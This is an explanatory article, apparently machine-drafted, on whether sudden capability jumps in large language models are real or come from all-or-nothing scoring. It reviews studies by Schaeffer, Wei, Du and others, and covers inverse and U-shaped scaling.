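# All-or-nothing tasks and the predictability of sudden AI capability gains

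## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, mostly improve gradually as their developers make them bigger and train them on more text. But on some tasks the improvement looks sudden. Smaller models fail almost every time, and then a larger one often succeeds. Since 2022, researchers have argued over whether these jumps are real changes in the models or result from how people score the models' answers, and whether anyone could have predicted the jumps.

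The most common example is addition. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was the largest of eight models of the same basic design, which ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested each model on 2,000 random problems in each of ten kinds of arithmetic. A typical problem was "What is 48 plus 76?" Some solved examples came before each problem, and only the exact answer counted. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) highlighted the results for three-digit addition. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion-parameter model 8% of the time, and the full GPT-3 80% of the time.

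Memorization does not explain GPT-3's success at addition. When Brown and colleagues searched its training text for 2,000 three-digit addition problems, they found only 17. GPT-3's wrong answers often left out a carried one, which looks like a slip in a calculation. Its accuracy also fell as the numbers got longer, from every two-digit sum to about a quarter of four-digit sums and a tenth of five-digit sums. However, OpenAI's series had no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the well-known curve shows a large rise in accuracy across a more than thirteenfold gap in size, but not how steep the rise was within that gap.

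### Models, losses and scores

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, called a token, from the tokens before it. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a short run of digits, and GPT-3's tokens averaged about 0.7 words. People can turn a surprising range of tasks into this kind of prediction. *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), a post from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives translation as an example. The user types the start of a sentence that says what a phrase is in Swahili, and the model completes it with the translation.

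Training adjusts the parameters so that the model gives more probability to the token that comes next. Loss measures how far the model falls short of giving that token a probability of 1. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At 0.9 the loss is 0.11, and at 1 it is zero.

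Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, about 3 × 10²³ for the full GPT-3. Researchers use "scale" loosely for compute, parameters and training data together, since developers have usually increased them together. A scaling law is a formula that links loss to scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, write a simple version as

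L(N) = (N/c)^α

where L is the loss per token, N the number of parameters, c a positive constant and α a negative number. If α were −0.1, every tenfold increase in parameters would cut the loss by about a fifth, whatever the starting size. Real losses follow curves of this kind closely over several orders of magnitude, and a developer can therefore estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it.

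Most people want to know what a model can do, not its loss on ordinary text, so they use benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test problems with a set method of scoring. A common method is exact match, an all-or-nothing score that gives 1 if the model's answer is identical to the correct one and 0 otherwise. It gives no partial credit, so if the problem is 48 plus 76, an answer of 7 scores 0, and so does 114, which comes from forgetting to carry the one.

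A benchmark score usually averages over many different problems. Testers can also give a model the same problem many times, because models normally choose their tokens partly at random and may solve a problem on one attempt after failing it on another. The pass rate is the share of those attempts that succeed. A model with a pass rate of one in a thousand will nearly always fail all of twenty attempts, so a measured pass rate of zero has to be interpreted alongside the number of attempts.

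### The 2022 definition of an emergent ability

Early in 2022 Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic pointed out that the loss of large models on a broad range of text was highly predictable, but their performance on particular tasks was not. They gave three examples, one of which was addition. Another was the performance of DeepMind's Gopher models on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, where guessing yields 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the 280-billion-parameter version reached 60%. The third example, writing computer programs, is weaker. A Google model's success rate rose from 6% to 13% as its size doubled, which was a real acceleration, but the model still failed most of the time.

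They explained how the two facts fit together by comparing them with the weather. Seasonal averages are easier to forecast than the temperature on a given day, because single values vary more than a broad average does. Similarly, any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can write, and performance on it can change quickly while performance on the whole changes smoothly. The comparison explains why the two facts are consistent, but it can't be used to predict which task will change or when.

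Researchers looked for further examples mainly in BIG-Bench, which *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) describes as a collection of 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions. The tasks ranged from mathematics to social bias and film recommendations, and contributors chose ones they believed were beyond the language models of the day. When BIG-Bench came out in 2022, the best models averaged under 20 on a scale where 100 stood for very good performance. Its creators also devised two measures of how performance on a task changes with scale. "Linearity" is high when performance climbs steadily with scale, and "breakthroughness" is high when it jumps at some point. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) count these measures among the first attempts to study the matter systematically.

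The common name for these sudden gains, "emergent abilities", comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). They borrowed the idea of emergence from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, and called an ability emergent when it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They wrote that performance stays near chance until models reach a certain scale, then rises well above chance. They collected examples from several companies' models. On a BIG-Bench arithmetic test, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA did so at 68 billion. Berti and colleagues counted 137 abilities in the full catalogue.

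CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Wei and colleagues' one-sentence definition of "emergent" doesn't mention suddenness or unpredictability, although the rest of their paper makes clear that they had both in mind. Taken literally, the definition would count a professional basketball player's skill as emergent, because the player lacked it at the age of five. The definition is also loose about what counts as "present". Wei and colleagues count three-digit arithmetic as present in GPT-3 from the 13-billion-parameter model, which got 8% of its additions right. Other writers use "emergent" differently, for instance for any ability that a model shows without explicit training for it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) lists this among several usages. The sense that compares smaller models with larger ones is the one that matters for questions of prediction.

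Current models have long passed the tasks on which the debate began. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, set 220 problems that included sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers of up to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 216 and Gemini 4 Argon 207, and all their errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Models do worse under some conditions. When Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, told models, most of them from 2025, to write just the answer to a sum, most were making some errors by 20 digits. But three-digit addition is no longer a useful test. BIG-Bench became easy for models almost as quickly, and GPT-4, a model from 2023, already matched or beat people on 17 of 23 tasks in a harder selection from it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern across the field, where tests that were supposed to stay difficult for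 years became too easy within months. The definition is still in use, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives it in the 2022 form, with a note that the suddenness is in dispute.

### Sharp changes and unpredictable ones

Schaeffer and colleagues separated two properties that earlier writers had tended to treat as one. Sharpness is how small a range of scale or training separates near-total failure from frequent success. Unpredictability means that the results of smaller or earlier models don't show at what point performance will rise. A change can have either property without the other.

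How sudden a change is does not determine whether its timing can be predicted. A pan of water that starts at 20 °C and warms by ten degrees a minute begins to boil abruptly after eight minutes, but a cook with a thermometer can predict when from two readings. The level of a large lake may rise or fall by only a few centimetres a month, yet nobody can predict the year in which it will reach the top of a particular jetty, because that depends on many seasons of rain.

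To predict when the water will boil, the cook needs to know the trend in temperature and that water boils at 100 °C. Someone who only watched for bubbles would know neither. In work on language models, the trend has been easier to find than the threshold. On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were near chance. That loss is a continuous proxy, a smoothly varying quantity that might help to predict an all-or-nothing score. But Wei and colleagues could not use it to work out the scale at which the score would start to rise.

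Forecasts based on a model's failures can be badly wrong. One example is Word in Context, a test in which the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The full GPT-3 did no better than chance on it. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested a different design as a remedy. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that redesign, at 540 billion parameters and roughly eight times GPT-3's training compute. GPT-3's developers could not tell from the flat scores up to that point whether the next step should be a different model or a bigger one.

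The parameter count at which an ability appears also varies between families of models, so the threshold in one family is a poor guide to the threshold in the next. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. They suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. The threshold for addition has fallen much further. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition problems, though all three are smaller than the GPT-3 version that scored 8% on three-digit sums.

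### Where a jump might come from

One possible explanation for a sudden gain is the way the task is scored. If a model gets steadily better at each digit of a sum, an exact-match score may show no improvement until the model starts getting whole answers right. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that most reported cases of emergence arose this way.

The structure of a task can also make its score all-or-nothing. Some tasks succeed only if every one of several steps succeeds, as when an intruder must find a weakness in a computer system, get in and then reach a protected file. An examiner can still count the steps that succeeded. A combination lock allows no such count, because the door stays shut whether one digit is wrong or all of them are. For a task like that, the all-or-nothing score may be the only one available to an outside observer, and choosing a better metric will not help.

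The jump may also come from how networks learn. Training could build a new internal method gradually, with little effect on the network's answers until the method is nearly complete. The change in behaviour would then be real and abrupt, though measurements inside the network might still detect the method forming beforehand. These explanations can all apply to the same jump, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence against the others. Even proof of a scoring effect on addition would not establish what happens on tasks with a different structure.

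The answer matters for dangerous-capability evaluations, in which developers and governments test whether a model could do something seriously harmful. CSET gives the example of models that suddenly become able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities, which would be harder to handle than a steady improvement of the same size. If a model fails every attempt at such a test because strict scoring hides gradual progress, a finer score can show how close the model has come and give its developers lead time, the interval between a warning and the arrival of the capability. If the task works like a lock, the failures may look the same one model before success as they did five models before.

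## How strict scoring turns steady improvement into a jump

During a lecture on emergent abilities, Rylan Schaeffer, then a graduate student at Stanford, began to suspect that scoring was behind the jumps. Many of the examples seemed to appear only under a few scoring methods. Schaeffer called those methods "very harsh judges" in an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023). Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that exact match on long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". Schaeffer and colleagues turned the idea into a formula and tested it in three ways.

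Their argument depends on four premises:

1. On the task in question, a model's error rate per token falls smoothly as models grow.
2. The strict score is a steep function of that error rate.
3. A smoother score measures the same ability.
4. People can predict what changes smoothly.

If all four are true, the jump comes from the score, and someone who had used a smoother score could have foreseen it. The three tests are mostly about how error rates and strict scores change with scale. Whether a smoother score measures the same ability is partly a matter of judgement. Testing whether smoothness allows prediction requires actual forecasts, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not make any.

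### From token errors to exact match

The formula starts from the scaling law for the loss on each token, (N/c)^α. Reversing the logarithm in the definition of loss gives p, the probability that the model gives the correct token:

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

As the number of parameters N grows, (N/c)^α shrinks towards zero and p climbs towards 1. Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and that exact match requires all of them to be right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is p multiplied by itself L times:

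accuracy ≈ p^L = exp(−L(N/c)^α)

The expected number of correct tokens is L × p, which rises in proportion to p. The table shows both quantities for a ten-digit answer with one token per digit. Its last column gives each model's size relative to the model in the top row, assuming the loss halves whenever model size doubles (α = −1).

| Chance that each digit is right | Expected correct digits out of ten | Chance that all ten are right | Relative model size |
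|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3% | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% | 69 |

When p goes from 0.5 to 0.7, the model gains two correct digits, but exact match rises by only about 3 percentage points. When p goes from 0.9 to 0.99, the model gains less than one correct digit, but exact match rises by 55 points. Someone who saw only the exact-match column would think the model had learned almost nothing in the first half of the table and nearly everything in the second.

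A small test makes the early progress even harder to see. Schaeffer and colleagues put a test's resolution, the smallest pass rate it can distinguish from zero, at one divided by the number of problems. A tester needs about 3,000 problems to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success from the model in the top row.

Researchers usually plot scores against the logarithm of model size, and on that kind of plot a longer answer moves the curve to the right without making it steeper. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) give the curve as y = exp(−Ae^(−αx)), where x is the logarithm of model size and α is now positive. The length of the answer affects only A, which determines where the rise happens, while α determines how steep it is. Under the assumption in the table, a ten-token answer reaches any given accuracy at ten times the model size that a one-token answer needs. Strict scoring therefore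 delays the rise, and a series of models can be on the flat part of the exact-match curve even though the number of digits they get right has already risen considerably.

The steepness has to come from the loss on the task itself, which must have fallen very fast to produce GPT-3's results on three-digit sums. By the formula, the negative logarithm of accuracy equals L times the loss per token. Accuracy rose from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion, so the loss per token must have fallen about elevenfold, whatever the length of the answer. Loss on ordinary text falls much more slowly. At that rate, with α = −0.1, the loss on the sums would have fallen by less than a quarter, and accuracy would have reached only about 14%. So strict scoring can explain this jump only if the model also improved very fast on individual digits. That improvement may well have been smooth, but the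 scaling laws for ordinary text don't establish that it was.

### Conjunctive tasks and thresholds

A ten-digit sum is a conjunctive task, meaning that every step has to succeed, though an examiner can check each one separately. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares such tasks to tossing several coins and needing heads on all of them. As the chance of heads on each coin rises, the chance of all heads stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply. Barak points out that reasoning often has this structure, because one wrong step in a long chain can make everything after it wrong.

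*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) compares 19 models on questions that take several steps to answer. Models with less training compute scored close to zero. Scores then rose sharply between a model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion that had been trained on three times as much text. In one group of questions, the last step was a simple division, which few people would call an emergent ability. After examining accuracy at each step, the researchers suggested that errors accumulating over the steps could explain the pattern.

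Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, makes the same point with what he calls a "combination lock" metric. In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, a 2024 letter to newsletter readers, he imagines a model that has to get ten independent digits right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises gradually from 0 to 1, its chance of getting all ten right will seem to jump, while the number of correct digits will rise gradually.

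The name is misleading, though, because Ng's example is a conjunctive task and a real combination lock is not. Someone with the answer key can count the correct digits and see that a model has gone from five to eight, but someone turning the dials of a real lock can't tell how many are right. Ng's smoother score can be calculated only because the examiner already knows the answer. Benchmark answers are usually known, but people also want to use models on problems that nobody has solved.

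A strict score can also produce a jump when a task has only one step. Barak's other analogy is an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases steadily with training and can be measured throughout, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Suppose the athlete's attempts vary in height with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. At an average height of 90 centimetres, the athlete clears the hurdle about 2% of the time. This rises to 50% at an average of 100 centimetres and about 98% at 110 centimetres.

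Multiple-choice tests work like the hurdle. The usual score is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, a model that moves from 45% to 55% on the correct one goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score is smoother. With two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability on the correct option, so the same model would go from 0.30 to 0.20, where lower is better. The average strict score over a whole test will jump only if the model crosses the threshold on many questions at around the same scale. If the questions vary a lot in difficulty, the crossings will be spread out and the average will rise gradually.

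### Three tests of the explanation

In their first test, Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same answers in two ways. They used the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to the public in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples before each problem. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match scores showed the familiar jump.

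The researchers then rescored the answers by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. This is a partial-progress metric, a score that gives credit for part of a task. If each digit is a token and the correct answer is 124, then 114 is one edit away and 7 is three edits away. Measured this way, performance improved smoothly with model size. Performance also got worse roughly in proportion to the length of the answer, as the formula predicts.

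They also generated more test problems to see whether the small models' scores were really zero. All four models did better than chance, even on exact match, which is good evidence that some of the reported zeros came from tests with too few problems. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, with each extra digit multiplying it by about the same factor.

The evidence for smoothness is weaker. There were only four models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. A line through four points can look smooth whatever happens between them. Berti and colleagues add that the plots of the larger test use a logarithmic axis for accuracy, on which a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. They also question edit distance as a measure of arithmetic, because an answer that is wrong by 7,000 can be a single edit from the correct one. Edit distance is a sensible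 way to track whether a model is learning the procedure, since a wrong digit in the thousands column is one failed step in a written addition, but it's a poor guide for someone who needs the correct sum.

The second test used published results from BIG-Bench. The researchers looked for jumps using the emergence score, a measure from the benchmark's creators. The score is the difference between a model family's best and worst results, divided by the typical change from one model size to the next (the square root of the median squared change). It is negative if performance got worse with scale. In an example from Berti and colleagues, four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The best and worst results differ by 85 points and the median change is 10 points, so the emergence score is 8.5.

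At most five of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench showed possible emergence by this measure. As a check, the researchers used Jason Wei's hand-compiled list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which includes 67 BIG-Bench tasks. Those tasks involved only four of the 39 metrics, and two of these, exact match and the multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the tasks.

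The significance of that figure depends on how common the two metrics are. BIG-Bench sets one preferred metric for each task. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) studied 134 of its tasks, and its description of the data mentions only exact match, the multiple-choice grade and ROUGE, which measures overlap between texts. If most tasks use exact match or multiple choice, most emergent abilities will appear under those metrics even if scoring doesn't cause the jumps. A better comparison would be the share of results under each metric that show a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores the same task with several metrics, and that the others showed no emergence. But that result also depends on their cut-off, which Berti and colleagues report was an emergence score above 100. That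 would exclude the rise from 20% to 90% in the example.

Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that some reported jumps may be due to chance. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, there are about 88,000 combinations in which a researcher could look for a jump (they mistakenly give the figure as about a million). Noise alone would probably produce apparent jumps in a few of them.

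The more direct part of the second test used Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were available. The researchers rescored tasks on which LaMDA jumped under the multiple-choice grade, using the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. This comparison matters most because only the score changed. But it covers only three tasks by Berti and colleagues' count, and they say one of those did not jump under the original score either. They also review later experiments in which some jumps remained under a smoother score.

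For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose. They chose image models because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported emergent abilities there. One experiment used autoencoders, small networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. As the networks grew, their average error fell smoothly. The researchers then scored each network by the share of images it rebuilt with an error below a fixed cut-off, and for some cut-offs this score jumped.

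Requiring several correct answers in a row produced similar results in image classification. Transformers (the type of network behind language models) had to classify every handwritten character in a short sequence, and an older type of image network had to recognise every digit in a set. Accuracy on single images rose steadily with network size, while the all-or-nothing score stayed low and then climbed. The independence assumption is more reasonable for these sets of digits than for the digits of a sum, because the images are separate test items and the network handles each one on its own.

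The image experiments show that strict scoring is enough to produce a jump, but they can't show that it produced the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues worded this point more carefully in the published version of their paper. In the preprint, they wrote that emergent abilities "are created by the researcher's choice of metrics", while in the published version they wrote that the choice of metric can explain them. They also wrote there that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that their claim concerns some of the cases reported earlier.

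### When errors depend on one another

Multiplying p by itself L times is correct only if errors are independent and equally likely at every token. Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that independence "is not true", and in an appendix that the constant error rate is also false. They keep both assumptions because the resulting curves look like the published ones. That is a fair reason to use the formula as an illustration, but the real exact-match curve can be far above or below the one the formula gives.

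Suppose a model gets 80% of the digits right across many ten-digit sums. If the errors are independent, it will get 11% of the sums completely right. If it instead gets every digit right on half of the sums and 60% of the digits right on the other half, the average is still 80%, but about 50% of the sums are completely right. In the extreme case, each sum is either entirely right or entirely wrong, and exact match is 80%. Errors that cluster in the same answers therefore raise exact match above the p^L expected from independent errors and bring it closer to the share of correct digits. When the two scores are equal, a jump in one is also a jump in the other, so the choice of score can't explain it.

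Systematic errors can have the opposite effect. A model might add each column correctly but never carry. On a test where every ten-digit sum needs exactly one carry, it would get nine of the ten digits right on every problem and score zero on exact match, where the formula would predict 35%. If it then learned to carry, exact match would go from 0 to 100%, while the number of correct digits per problem would go from nine to ten. The partial score would have shown that the model was close, but not when it would learn to carry.

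Error rates also change with the length of the answer. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from that year, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks that repeat one operation many times. The models had no calculators or other tools. The tasks included replacing every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, adding integers, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, accuracy would fall by the same factor with each extra position. None of the 19 combinations of model and task followed this pattern. Accuracy stayed near perfect on short strings and then collapsed faster than the pattern allows. The length at which a model got half the answers right ranged from 7 positions to 344.

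The same researchers checked this by splitting the quantum-mechanics problems into pieces. The length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro was right half the time rose from about 80 positions to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. If errors were independent and equally likely throughout, splitting would not have helped, because the chance of getting both halves right would equal the chance of getting the whole right.

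Models can fail at long tasks sooner than their accuracy on a single step suggests, partly because they can be thrown off by their own mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that if a model stayed at 99% accuracy on every step, its chance of a flawless run would fall below one half only at step 69. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning first, fell below one half within 15 turns.

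To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns that the model sees. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. Earlier errors affected larger models just as much, but did not affect models that reason before they answer. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single reply.

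These results imply that an error rate measured on short answers will be too low for long ones, so the strict score on long tasks will start to rise later than p^L predicts. If newer models also lose less accuracy as answers get longer, the rise will be steeper, because the basic error rate and its growth with length are both falling.

The number of steps is uncertain too. In a long piece of text, most tokens are easy or unimportant, and a poor word choice does not ruin the result. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that reliability over long outputs depends on a small number of decisions. If so, L should count only those decisions, and long outputs are much less likely to fail than a calculation over every token would suggest.

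The formula also treats every error as final, but a software agent that runs the wrong command may notice and try again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reviews evidence that agents often fail to do this. In repeated runs of Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools, the rate of departures from the usual sequence of actions was 22.7 points higher when the previous action had also been a departure. In the paper's model of long tasks, an agent's chance of finishing depends mainly on how often it detects an error and recovers. An agent could therefore improve sharply on long tasks without becoming more accurate at single steps, and a score based only on the accuracy of each step would not show the change.

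## Evidence that some jumps survive a smoother score

If strict scoring caused a jump, the jump should disappear when researchers use a smoother score for the same answers, but on some tasks it remains. These cases are relevant to two premises of the measurement argument: that error rates on the task fall smoothly as models grow, and that a smoother score measures the same ability as the strict one.

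### Jason Wei's reply

Jason Wei answered critics of emergent abilities in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a year after the 2022 paper that defined the term. He argues that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants exactly 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei sees no use in giving it partial credit and thinks any rule for how much to give would be arbitrary. He also wants benchmarks to measure the behaviour people care about, because researchers build models to do well on them.

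That is a good reason to report exact-match scores, but they show little about how the model changed, including whether it was getting closer to the right answer before its score jumped. A smoother score doesn't have to give partial credit. If the right answer is 38, the probability the model gives to 38 includes no credit for 37. If the model picks its tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the probability of the right answer is the pass rate. Wei's objection therefore applies much more to edit distance than to probability.

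Other critics had attributed the jumps to the graphs, which used logarithmic axes and showed few models. Wei replied that developers do increase size by multiples (the PaLM models have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters), and that one of the jumps in the 2022 paper is still visible on an ordinary axis. Wei largely conceded the point about the number of models. Adding one parameter to a million-parameter model would not take it from guessing to 90%, and the curve would probably look smooth with enough sizes in between. Wei still argues that performance stays flat and then rises in a way nobody could have extrapolated from the flat part.

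### Jumps under partial credit

Wei's stronger evidence is a set of tasks on which performance jumps even under smoother scores. In an appendix to the 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues plotted every metric BIG-Bench provided for three tasks in which the model writes out its answer. These metrics included BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlap with a reference answer, and BLEURT, a neural network trained to rate how similar two texts are. All three give credit for partly right answers, and the jump appeared under each.

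Schaeffer and colleagues explain some of these jumps well by showing that a score can give partial credit and still be steep. In their simulations, one version of ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only from 5% to 10%. If there are several reference answers, this version can combine matches from all of them, which helps models with few errors the most. BLEU is also somewhat steep, because it combines matches on single words with matches on runs of two, three and four words. If a model gets each word right with probability p and errors are independent, BLEU is roughly p^2.5, so it would rise from 0.18 to 0.77 as p went from 0.5 to 0.9. That exaggerates the improvement, but it wouldn't make steady progress look like a flat line followed by a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues give no similar explanation for BLEURT.

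A sudden change in the loss is harder to attribute to the choice of metric, because researchers calculate the loss directly from the model's probabilities. On three of the tasks where Google's LaMDA models jumped, Wei and colleagues found an "elbow" at the scale of the jump, where the loss on the correct answers began to fall faster. Wei later singled out one of the three, converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet (a set of symbols for speech sounds), where the loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. Berti and colleagues also list this task among four whose jumps they think the choice of metric can't explain.

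This evidence is limited because it involves so few models. The bend depends largely on two LaMDA models, with 68 and 137 billion parameters, each trained once. Wei and colleagues also chose the tasks because scores on them had jumped. If one large model did unusually well on a task by chance, it would score well on every metric, so agreement between metrics doesn't rule out luck.

The same appendix shows how a smooth score can miss the ability being tested, in this case choosing the right option over the wrong ones. On three multiple-choice tasks, the loss on the correct option fell steadily while accuracy stayed near chance, but the loss on the wrong options fell too. On average, the two losses began to diverge only at the scale where accuracy rose.

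### A threshold in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had many more data points in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, using the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same basic design and the same way of splitting text into tokens. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks.

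They then plotted scores against each model's loss on its training text instead of against the model's size. Models of different sizes with the same loss had nearly the same scores. Scores improved steadily from the start on eight of the benchmarks, but on the other four they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects; C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese; and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

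To test whether strict scoring caused the jumps, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The first, the average probability of the correct option, began to improve at the same loss threshold as accuracy. The second was a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors on all four options, so lower is better. A model that always puts 100% on option A scores 1.5 on average, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, so a model can improve from 1.5 to 0.75 without learning anything about the questions. The models' Brier scores improved before the threshold but fell below 0.75 only after it.

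Du and colleagues provide the best evidence that some jumps survive a smoother score, and their work also weakens one of Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues calculated the score that guessing would get on each task in the plot of those results, assuming that the plotted scores were divided by the number of options. Only the largest model did better than guessing. If that assumption is right, most of the smooth improvement comes from models becoming less confident in their wrong answers, and the ability still appears only in the largest model.

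A loss threshold can be useful for prediction. Suppose the loss on a mixture of text can never fall below 1.7, and the rest of the loss shrinks in proportion to model size raised to the power −0.3. A developer whose model has a loss of 2.3 can calculate that a model with about 1.8 times as many parameters will reach 2.2. The threshold also explains why a smaller model sometimes gains an ability that a larger one lacks, since more training data also lowers the loss. Du and colleagues point out that LLaMA-13B beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more tokens.

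But the threshold has to be known before it can be used to predict a jump, and Du and colleagues found theirs by training models that crossed it. Their results at losses above 2.2 did not show that 2.2 would be the turning point. The number also can't be applied to another company's models, because loss values depend on the training text and how it is split into tokens. It is also unclear why performance on four quite different benchmarks should turn at the same loss, though Du and colleagues suggest that these are simply the harder ones.

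The measurement argument could still explain some of these results. The researchers tried continuous scores only on the two exam benchmarks. They scored GSM8K's multi-step problems by exact match, so strict scoring could account for the bend in that curve. Scores also rose gradually once the loss had passed the threshold, so the curves bend but don't leap suddenly from failure to success.

### Scores that fall before they rise

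On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones, until a still larger model does better. Wei's reply uses this pattern as an example of a jump that no change of metric would smooth out. On a task that fits the formula p^L, the score can fall only if p falls. That would mean the error rate was rising, contrary to the premise that it falls smoothly.

The best-known examples come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Of more than 80 entries, 11 won prizes. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then tested four sizes of PaLM on the winning tasks. The largest, with 540 billion parameters, was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose again on six of the 11 tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one.

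Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. One of the prize tasks adds a "not" to ordinary multiple-choice questions. The smallest models can't answer the questions at all, so they score at chance. Medium-sized models can answer the original question but miss the "not", so they score below chance. Larger models take the "not" into account. Wei, Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that a single worked example in the prompt changed the results on the four remaining tasks to a U shape or a flat line.

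A rise in score after a fall doesn't always mean the model has gained the ability. On the negated questions, even the best PaLM model was close to chance. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that on three of the U-shaped tasks, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones.

Falls of this kind may also be hidden inside ordinary benchmarks. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models on MMLU and several BIG-Bench tasks, using a version of the Brier score that depends only on the probability of the correct option. The score improved smoothly on a Persian question-answering task, but on MMLU and arithmetic it still rose sharply after a flat stretch.

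When Wu and Lo sorted the questions by difficulty, they found that the flat stretch consisted of two opposite trends. As models grew, they first got worse at the hard questions and then better. On easy questions they improved, got worse and then improved again. The two trends roughly cancelled out until models began improving on the easy questions again, at about the scale where the overall score began to rise sharply. On one hard question, about which way heat does not flow, small models tended to choose answers that would be right without the "not".

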